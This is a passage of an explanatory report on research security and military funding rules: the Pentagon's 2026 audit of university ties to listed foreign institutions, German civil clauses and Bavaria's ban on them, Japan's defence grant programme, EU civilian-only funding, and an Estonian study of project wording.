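### The August order

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had told 30 universities to review their ties with listed institutions and report back by 31 August. It also asked about organisations linked to "rebranded" Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-funded centres for language and culture.

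The Pentagon did not name the 30 universities, but an unnamed official gave reporters a list. It included MIT, Harvard and Johns Hopkins, as well as Drake University in Iowa and Northeastern State University in Oklahoma. Physics World noted that the Pentagon hadn't explained its choice, and that the administration had been attacking prominent universities over other issues. Those attacks don't easily explain why the list includes smaller universities.

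The order went much further than the funding ban, covering all academic, financial and research collaborations with the listed bodies, whoever paid for them. The Department of War made a university's eligibility for future federal research funding depend on complying. The order was close to the House proposal that Congress had dropped, but it applied to fewer foreign institutions. In *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations*, the lawyers Braverman, Schroeder and Tom (2026) advised universities to find out the legal authority for the request, not to end foreign relationships automatically, and to record their reasons for keeping the less risky ones.

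Spreitzer objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She said most of the council's members had moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions years earlier, and she worried that the Pentagon would hold universities responsible for partnerships older than the list.

### More than 80 terminations

On 19 October the Pentagon announced that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" their relationships with listed institutions. The audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some were "precautionary" and involved bodies not on the list (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'*).

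Other accounts made the result sound more definite. The select committee wrote of more than 80 collaborations with Chinese entities, although the Pentagon's list also covers Russia and Iran. The College Fix's headline, *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026), described each "termination-related action" as an ended agreement. Such an action could be the end of a joint laboratory or of a student exchange unused for years, and the total doesn't distinguish between them.

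Joseph Jewell, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for science and technology, commended seven universities, including Penn State and the University of Texas at Austin, for not "settling for minimum compliance", as Newsroom America reported in *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). The Pentagon did not say in its announcement that any of the 30 audited universities would lose money. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, warned that universities that failed to meet the standards were "on notice", and the Pentagon said it would keep assessing those with problematic ties. It seems to have announced no second round by early December.

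### What a researcher with a listed co-author must do

Suppose an American engineer asks the Navy for a grant to study how batteries age. In 2024 she published a paper with a chemist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Officials like her proposal. Before awarding the grant, they check its key researchers against the Department of War's 2026 decision matrix, a table of risks and required responses.

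The chemist's university joined the list only in July 2026, but officials must use the lists in force at the time of the review, so the 2024 paper counts. They must therefore require "mitigation", or steps to reduce the risk, which they choose case by case. Under the matrix, co-authorship should not be a reason to reject a proposal. In practice, officials have asked applicants to explain such ties and have set conditions on relationships with co-authors, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026).

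The engineer must disclose any post she holds at a listed institution and any part she has in a foreign talent programme. She must then follow the mitigation plan and keep the chemist and his university's equipment out of the Navy project. Small changes to her situation would change the result.

| Change to the example | Result under the 2026 matrix |
|---|---|
| The chemist would take part in the Navy project | Prohibited unless the Pentagon grants a waiver |
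| She had an honorary post at his university three years ago | Mitigation required |
| They applied for a patent together three years ago | Mitigation required |
| Their only joint paper appeared six years ago | No mitigation needed for the paper |
| She was a graduate student at his university | Does not count as an affiliation |

The 2026 matrix is more lenient than the previous one because it looks back five years instead of ten, but stricter because it uses 13 government lists instead of four. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, points out that the check on co-authors is hard for universities to manage because some papers have many international authors who contributed very little.

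The engineer could also keep working with the chemist on a separate, charity-funded project, because the ban applies only to research described in the Pentagon proposal. But a cautious engineer might well stop. According to the introduction to the list, collaborating with anyone at a listed institution may harm a researcher's eligibility for federal money. A new joint paper would also require mitigation the next time the engineer applied.

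### What the ban can protect

The engineer can publish her results when she finishes the Navy project, and the chemist in Shanghai can read them. The rule restricts who takes part in the research, but not its topic or publication. By contrast, a review of pathogen research can stop an experiment no matter who runs it, and classification keeps a result from everyone without clearance.

Excluding the chemist can therefore protect only what the paper leaves out, including unpublished data, practical skill and knowledge of which approaches failed. These can be valuable, since a published method often omits the tricks that make it work. But the American team loses access to the same things from its Chinese partner. The rule is also somewhat at odds with the NSDD-189 policy of leaving unclassified fundamental research unrestricted.

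### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that American taxpayers should not help a rival's armed forces. Its best-known evidence comes from a September 2025 investigation by the Select Committee on the CCP, which found about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that involved both Pentagon funding and Chinese institutions. Just over half had partners linked to China's defence research and industry.

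The investigators used AI to help find the papers, and university representatives identified mistakes. The committee's report named a Wuhan laboratory as the sponsor of nine papers, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal money. The report also classed a Chinese paper on transistors as Pentagon-funded because it cited Pentagon-funded work. These few errors don't overturn the count of 1,400, but they suggest it is approximate.

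The count shows that these collaborations were common, but not what China gained from them beyond the published papers. The January memorandum ordered a year-long assessment of the damage in selected cases, including some from the committee's report. That assessment may provide better evidence.

*A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations* (Probasco and Toney, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified papers that scientists at Pentagon institutions had written with colleagues from the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven Chinese universities with historical ties to the defence industry. Some concerned cancer treatment or defending the Earth against asteroids, while others covered underwater acoustics, sensor jamming and swarms of drones. The Pentagon has an obvious reason to object to the second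 group, although the study did not try to determine which country benefited more.

### The case against the partner rules

China is now one of the most productive countries in science, so American researchers lose good partners when they avoid it. Experts told Times Higher Education that the "steady erosion" of research ties harms both countries (*Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'*, 2026). A ban limited to defence laboratories would do little harm, but the harm grows as the list expands to include whole civilian universities.

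Universities also have reason to do more than the rules require. A university may lose federal funding if it keeps the wrong partner, whereas dropping a harmless one only draws complaints from a few professors. The University of Illinois, one of the 30, told its researchers to use "extreme caution" even in informal collaborations with listed institutions. The precautionary terminations fit this pattern, which the Pentagon encouraged by praising universities for exceeding the minimum. Some of those partners may have been dangerous, but outsiders can't tell without knowing who they were.

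Critics also fear that officials will treat Chinese-born scientists as suspects. Under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme of the first Trump administration, prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and later dropped nearly all the charges. About 30% of its 77 cases accused academics of hiding Chinese partners or funding, but often the ties did not exist or the academics had no duty to disclose them. Some academics did conceal ties, including Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist whom a jury convicted after he lied to Pentagon investigators about his part in a Chinese talent programme.

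The 2026 matrix partly addresses the worry about discrimination, because it is based on affiliations and funding, not ethnicity or where somebody studied. But a scientist who began her career in China is more likely to have co-authors there, so officials will check her more often even if they apply the matrix fairly. In January 2026, GAO's *Research Security* recommended that agencies assess their safeguards against discrimination.

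Fewer Chinese scientists appear to be choosing to leave China. About 30% of China-educated authors at the AI conference NeurIPS were still in China in 2019, compared with 68% in 2025, according to figures C4ISRNET cites. American suspicion and better jobs in China may both have contributed. But of about 100 Chinese-origin authors at American institutions in 2019, 87% were still in the United States in 2025.

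### How joint publication with China has changed

Probasco and Toney found 136,008 papers published between 2000 and 2021 with at least one author from a Pentagon organisation or one of its affiliated research centres. About 2% also had an author in China. The number of these joint papers peaked at 245 in 2019 and fell 11% to 219 in 2021.

The pandemic, which began during this period, is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the other leading partner countries did not show the same decline. Papers with the Seven Sons never reached 25 in a year and dropped sharply from 2019, a year after Congress passed the act containing section 1286. The public list and the funding ban came later, so they can't have caused either fall. Political pressure may have discouraged researchers before any rule required them to stop.

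The CSET figures leave out most of the university research discussed here, because they count only papers with an author who is a Pentagon scientist or works at an affiliated center. They miss papers by professors who have Pentagon grants but no such co-author. The select committee counted 1,400 papers in two years, or about 700 a year, which is over three times the CSET figure for 2021. The difference mostly reflects what each study counted and doesn't show that collaboration rose after 2021.

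Publication data can't yet show the effects of the 2026 audit, because papers appear months or years after the research is done. Researchers could later compare joint papers involving Fudan and the other newly listed universities to those involving similar Chinese universities that stayed off the list. Comparing the 30 audited universities with the rest would be less reliable, because the Pentagon hasn't explained how it chose them. Neither comparison would show whether the terminations protected anything. Judging that would require the Pentagon to disclose what the partnerships did and what the foreign partners could have learned from them.

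## Civilian-only research rules in Germany, Japan and the European Union

American universities that gave up secret military work after the Vietnam protests mostly kept their open Pentagon grants. Some universities and funders elsewhere have tried to exclude all military research, even when the researchers could publish everything. The best-known rules of this kind are in Germany, Japan and the European Union, where governments have been trying to loosen them, especially since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

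### What German civil clauses require

A civil clause commits a university to research for civilian or peaceful purposes only. The University of Bremen adopted the first one in 1986, and about 70 German universities and colleges now have one, according to Goessner (2025), a lawyer who campaigns against military influence on education. Some German states have also put such clauses into their higher education laws.

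The clauses differ in how much research they exclude. Bremen's academic senate rejected any part in research with a military use or aim, and asked staff to turn down topics and funding that could serve armament. Read literally, this excludes a great deal of research, because an army could use almost any improvement in batteries or materials. The Technical University of Darmstadt adopted a narrower clause in 2012, under which researchers should direct their work towards civilian uses. An engineer there could develop a better car battery even if a navy might later use it in submarines.

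Enforcement is usually weak. Many clauses are general commitments in a university's charter, with no inspector or penalty, so the university relies on professors to report doubtful projects. Darmstadt has an ethics committee that can advise on such projects.

A university that wanted to be stricter would face a legal problem, because the German constitution protects each academic's freedom of research. Goessner (2024) argues that this freedom allows a university to limit itself voluntarily. But a university adopts a clause by vote, so the limit is not voluntary for a professor who voted against it.

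### Bavaria's ban on civil clauses

In July 2024 Bavaria passed a law to support the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. No Bavarian university had a civil clause, but the law forbade them to adopt one. Under the law, universities should cooperate with the Bundeswehr, and must do so whenever the state's science ministry, at the Bundeswehr's request, finds it necessary for national security. The bill allowed Germany and its NATO allies to use research results for military purposes, according to slides from ZaPF, a conference of physics students.

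Wolfgang Fackler, a member of the governing CSU party, defended the bill in the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament, by arguing that there is no freedom without security. He called the bill a model for the rest of Germany. In its comments on the draft, Universität Bayern, the association of the state's universities, broadly agreed that the threat had grown and that universities should be willing to cooperate with the Bundeswehr, which does not mean it wanted a ministry to order them to.

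About 200 plaintiffs, including the education union GEW, challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional court. On 3 March 2026, the court struck down compulsory cooperation because only the federal parliament can make laws on defence, according to its *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026). Since Bavaria had no power to impose the duty, imposing it also violated academic freedom. The court upheld the milder provision that universities should cooperate.

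The ban on civil clauses also stands, but the court threw out that part of the case without fully examining it. The judges reasoned that the ban adds to the individual scientist's freedom, because it only stops a university from blocking an inventor who wants to offer results to the army. It does not let the army take anybody's results. The judges accepted that the ban might interfere with a university's right to govern itself, but held that only a university or faculty could complain of that, and none had joined the case.

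GEW's *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr-Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026) called the ruling an important partial success for the union. Stemmler's *Zum Abschuss freigegeben* (2026), an article in the left-wing newspaper Junge Welt, described a triumphant state government that can now forbid civil clauses. In practice it can, at least until a Bavarian university itself goes to court.

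Both sides appealed to academic freedom, but they meant different people's freedom. A professor in Bavaria can still turn down a military contract, but she and her colleagues can no longer make refusal the rule for everyone. This matters most to junior researchers who would find it hard to refuse alone.

### German committees that judge each project

Germany also has a system for assessing how research results could be misused, regardless of who funds the research. In 2014 the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of academic research, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, published recommendations on security-relevant research. They also set up a joint committee to promote the recommendations, and many universities and institutes have since formed local ethics committees.

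These committees deal with work whose results somebody could directly misuse to do serious harm, for example to people's lives or the environment. The scientist is expected to consider the risks first and can then ask the committee for advice. The committee may suggest a safer experiment or a different way of publishing, or in an extreme case advise against doing the work. The scientist normally remains responsible for the decision.

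An ethics committee's decision would often differ from what a civil clause requires. A civil clause would have allowed the Australian mousepox experiment because it was about pest control, but a committee would have had good reason to ask what else the altered virus might do. A strict civil clause would exclude an army-funded study of how to stop bleeding, though a committee would probably see little to worry about.

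The committees are therefore better suited to handling dangerous knowledge, but they don't address the objection of someone who wants no part in war, because lawful use by Germany's own armed forces is not necessarily misuse. Like the American rules on pathogens, the system also relies on scientists to report their own risky work.

### The Science Council of Japan and research for war

Japan's restraint comes from the Second World War, when the state mobilised its academics. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 that they would never again take part in research for the purpose of war. It repeated the pledge in 1967, after learning that the US Army had helped pay for an international physics conference in Japan.

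The Council issued a third statement in March 2017, about a new grant programme run by the Japanese defence ministry. It objected that the programme had a clear military purpose and reaffirmed its earlier statements, according to a 2026 editorial on universities and military research in the Shinano Mainichi Shimbun, a regional newspaper in Nagano. The Council also recommended that universities review such research before allowing it.

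None of these statements had legal force. A university could ignore them, and some did.

### How the Japanese defence grants work

The ministry began the programme in 2015. Asonuma (2015), a defence official, said that the boundary between civilian and military technology was blurring and that the ministry needed an efficient way to take in useful civilian work. Japan's Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (2026), the part of the ministry that runs the programme, describes the terms in a briefing for applicants.

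The agency chooses the research themes, and applicants propose projects within them. The 23 themes for 2026 include artificial intelligence, the control of several drones at once, high-power lasers and hypersonic technology. A committee of outside experts, such as professors, selects the winners. They consider how original a proposal is, how widely its results might matter and whether it fits the theme. Unlike the officials who judge the Pentagon's MURI proposals, they do not score usefulness to the military.

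The agency promises not to restrict publication, give researchers secret information or classify their results. Researchers need to notify it before publishing only if they expect a large effect on society. An agency scientist follows each project but may not change the plan against the researcher's will.

These terms are generous and should satisfy anybody who objects only to secrecy, but the programme still isn't neutral about topics. According to the agency's leaflet, it aims to secure Japan's technological superiority and excludes research that seeks only the truth. The ministry exerts its influence when it writes the list of themes, before any professor sees a proposal.

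Applicants also need their employer's consent. A Japanese university can therefore keep all its staff out of the programme, and many did.

### Why university applications fell and then recovered

The figures up to 2025 come from the agency's briefing, and those for 2026 come from the Shinano Mainichi Shimbun. "Universities" here includes technical colleges and shared research institutes. Each application is counted under its lead institution.

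| Year | Budget (¥ billion) | Applications from universities | Applications from others | Awards to universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 51 | 4 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 21 | 5 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 82 | 0 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 61 | 3 |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 9 | 92 | 3 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 111 | 2 |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 12 | 79 | 5 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 91 | 1 |
| 2023 | 11.2 | 23 | 96 | 5 |
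| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 159 | 8 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 217 | 20 |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 | 269 | 30 |

The largest fall in applications to the programme came in 2016, before the Council's 2017 statement. Applications from companies and public institutes fell as steeply that year as those from universities, so part of the reason was probably that the programme offered little money and few awards. Asia Business Daily's *Not Conducting War Technology Research"... Japanese Scientists Opposing the 'Far-Right'* links a sharp fall in applications to the statement, after which many universities decided not to apply.

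In 2017 the programme's budget grew 18-fold. Applications from companies and public institutes roughly quadrupled, while those from universities stayed level and then halved. The astrophysicist Satoru Ikeuchi told the Communist Party's newspaper that the Council's objection might be the cause, as Japan Press (2019) reported. Hokkaido University withdrew from the programme in 2018. The effect of the Council's statement is hard to separate from that of the wider campaign around it, but together they seem to have kept universities away from a good deal of funding for about six years.

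Several things changed before the recovery. In 2022 the Council acknowledged that civilian and military applications overlap. Asia Education Review's *University interest surges as applications triple for Japan's defence fund* calls this a reversal, although a person can accept the overlap and still oppose research for war. In 2025 the agency began offering subsidies for scientists' independent research alongside its research contracts. In 2026 it added medicine as a theme, including treatment for wounds and post-traumatic stress. Medicine accounted for 11 of that year's 47 awards, according to a Kyodo report relayed by Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency.

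Universities also needed the money. The government has cut its grants to national universities since it turned them into separate corporations in 2004, and the Shinano Mainichi Shimbun compares the result to starving a city under siege. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) gives financial pressure and a less stable world as reasons for the change.

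Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said that academia's attitude to defence had clearly changed (J-CAST News, 2026). Universities have become more willing to apply for defence grants, but applications don't show whether scientists now approve of defence research or have run out of other funders.

Shinshu University in Nagano is one of the universities that now let staff apply for defence grants. It had barred applications because the military might use the results, but it changed its policy in November 2025 and won three awards the following year, including one for storing hydrogen and methane at ordinary pressure. The university says it screened the proposals strictly. The Shinano Mainichi Shimbun objects that nobody outside the university knows how it screened them, and that managers did not engage with the staff and students who opposed the change.

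### The Council loses its place in the state

The Council's relations with the government had meanwhile worsened. In 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six scholars the Council had nominated as members. They had still not been appointed when their terms ran out in September 2026. In June 2025 parliament passed a law to turn the Council from a state body into a separate corporation, although the Council had asked for fundamental changes to the bill to protect its independence.

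The new corporation began work on 1 October 2026 with 229 members and elected Kazuto Kato, a medical scientist, as president. Kato promised to defend the corporation's independence and said that security questions needed ethical and historical judgement as well as scientific knowledge, according to Shimbun Akahata (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper.

Critics such as the Shinano Mainichi Shimbun argue that the change gives the government more room to interfere, and link it to the rush of applications. Government pressure on the Council may have discouraged resistance. The law itself can't have caused the first big jump, because the 2025 call closed in May, a month before parliament passed it.

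The Japanese government now wants closer ties with academia than its grants provide. In July 2026 it adopted a strategy to set up research bases for dual-use technology outside universities by fiscal year 2030, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech* (2026). The Asahi Shimbun's *Japanese government wants academics collaborating on defence research* describes separate buildings with tighter security at the entrance. In November Akahata reported that the defence ministry also planned to commission weapons research from universities starting in fiscal year 2027. The newspaper opposes the plan, and the money still depended on the next budget. If the plan goes ahead, universities will have to decide whether to accept research with a stated military goal, which is harder than deciding whether to study hydrogen storage for the ministry.

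### The European Union's separate budgets

A 2021 European Union (EU) regulation required projects funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, to have an "exclusive focus on civil applications". The programme began with a budget of about €95 billion. The European Commission, the EU's executive, judged projects by their intended use. Researchers could work on a technology that an army might also want, such as a drone or a new sensor, as long as they developed it for civilian use.

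The programme's civilian-only rule still allowed some security research. The programme had a civil security section that covered policing and border control, so a team could develop surveillance equipment for border guards and comply with the rule.

The EU pays for military research from a separate budget, the European Defence Fund, which started in 2021 with about €8 billion for seven years. The fund supports groups of companies and research institutes from several member states, with about a third of the money for research and the rest for developing equipment. Universities can join these groups, so the EU's civilian-only rule separates the money without keeping academics out of defence work. On ethical grounds, the fund does not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over whom they attack.

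In January 2024 the Commission published three options. It could keep the two budgets and improve the links between them, drop the civilian rule in parts of the next research programme, or create a new fund for dual-use research. In July 2025 it proposed allowing the programme that starts in 2028 to support dual-use work. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal before it can become law.

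The change would let a team whose sensor has both medical and military uses pursue both without splitting the project between two funders. But a Horizon Europe grant would no longer assure a scientist's students and foreign colleagues that she was not being paid to work for an army, and they would have to check the individual grant.

### Estonia's research after 2014

Research labelled civilian may still become more useful for defence. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (Gao and Ding, September 2026) examines whether the descriptions of funded projects in Estonia, which borders Russia, changed after war began in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine in 2014.

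They took 17,952 projects dated 2000 to 2019 from Estonia's public research database, regardless of who funded them. For comparison, they collected 5,449 abstracts of academic papers about wars, crises and related technologies, and matched each with an unrelated paper from the same field and year.

A computer turned every text into a list of numbers, one for each word or two-word phrase. A number was high if the text used the phrase often and few other texts did. Gao and Ding averaged the lists for the war and crisis papers (p) and for the ordinary papers (n). The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gave a direction:

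d = (p − n) / |p − n|

Each project's score was the product g · d, where g is the project's own list, also scaled to length one. A higher score means the project's wording is closer to that of the war and crisis papers. Gao and Ding calculated separate scores for openly warlike language, for dual-use technology and for eight fields such as energy and medicine. They then fitted a straight line to the yearly averages and tested for a jump or a change of slope in 2014.

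The average dual-use score rose faster after 2014, by an extra 0.0003 a year, or about 0.0015 by 2019. Yearly averages over the whole period ranged only from 0.0056 to 0.0108. Openly warlike language did not increase in the average project. When Gao and Ding gave more weight to better-funded projects, the dual-use score jumped in 2014 instead of rising gradually, and warlike language also appeared to jump, though the evidence for this was weaker. Computer science, energy and engineering moved most towards the language of crisis research, while materials and the life sciences moved away from it.

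Gao and Ding conclude that a nearby war can shift research towards preparedness without making it openly military. This is plausible, but their evidence that the war caused the shift is fairly weak, and they describe the result as an association. They had only 20 yearly averages and no comparison country. The dual-use score had also dropped in 2004 and then been recovering for years. A straight line through such a dip understates how fast the score was rising before the war, which could make the later rise look new.

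The EU also began a new research programme, Horizon 2020, in 2014, and the Estonian database includes projects with European money. New calls for work on energy and digital technology could have changed the wording of Estonian projects even without the war in the Donbas. A comparison with Portugal or Ireland, which had the same European programme but no border with Russia, would help to separate the programme's effect from the war's.

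Horizon 2020 also had a civilian-only rule. The study doesn't separate projects by funder, so it can't show whether work under that rule changed, and it didn't test the effect of civilian-only rules in general. But its measure illustrates why such rules are hard to apply, since a project to protect an electricity grid can become more valuable to a country's defence even if its description never mentions the military.

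### Independence against defence

Supporters of civilian-only rules argue that universities need some distance from the armed forces to stay independent, because a department that pays its staff with defence money will find it harder to criticise defence policy or drop a topic the ministry likes. This argument carries particular weight in Japan, where academics have seen a state at war take over the universities. A rule that covers everyone at a university also protects those who would like to refuse defence money, such as young scientists who might otherwise lose a job to a colleague who accepts it.

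Trust is another argument for civilian-only rules. Patients, students and foreign partners may work more readily with a university that they know does nothing for an army. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on people believing the rule, and a university that doesn't enforce its civil clause may be giving an assurance it can't honour.

Opponents reply that civilian research cannot be separated from military research. A hydrogen tank based on Shinshu's research, for example, could supply a bus or a military vehicle. This is a serious problem for a rule like Bremen's, under which staff are asked to avoid anything that could serve armament. It is less serious for a rule against research commissioned by an army, because a contract for a missile is easy to recognise as military.

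They also argue, as defenders of Pentagon grants do, that refusing is irresponsible when a country is under threat. A German university can answer that others are doing the work, since some Fraunhofer institutes, which do applied research outside the universities, take on defence research, and the Bundeswehr has its own universities. That answer is fair as long as those institutions can meet the need, but it is weaker if the best researchers in a field all work at universities that refuse.

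Security threats are a better reason to persuade universities to cooperate with the military than to compel them. Bavaria's ban on civil clauses was unnecessary because its universities had none and already supported such cooperation.

### Did the rules change what scientists studied?

Japan provides the clearest evidence that restraint affects behaviour. Universities won 28 of the defence grants from 2015 to 2023, and 58 in the next three years. As with Pentagon grants, the figures don't show what the scientists would otherwise have studied. A chemist whose university barred defence agency grants may have done the same work on gas storage with civilian money, or may not have done it at all.

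The increase since 2024 makes a better test possible. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, as economists did for the US Air Force's competitions, and see whether the winners' publications moved towards the agency's themes. They could also compare universities that lifted their bans in different years.

The effect of German civil clauses is harder to assess. Universities with little defence research probably found it easiest to adopt one, so the clause may not be why they do little military work. Weak enforcement also makes a large effect less likely. North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, required civil clauses by law from 2014 and dropped the requirement in 2019. Researchers could compare its universities with those in neighbouring states before and after these changes. They would need records of who paid for each project and for what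 purpose, but universities that trust professors to follow the clause may never have kept these.
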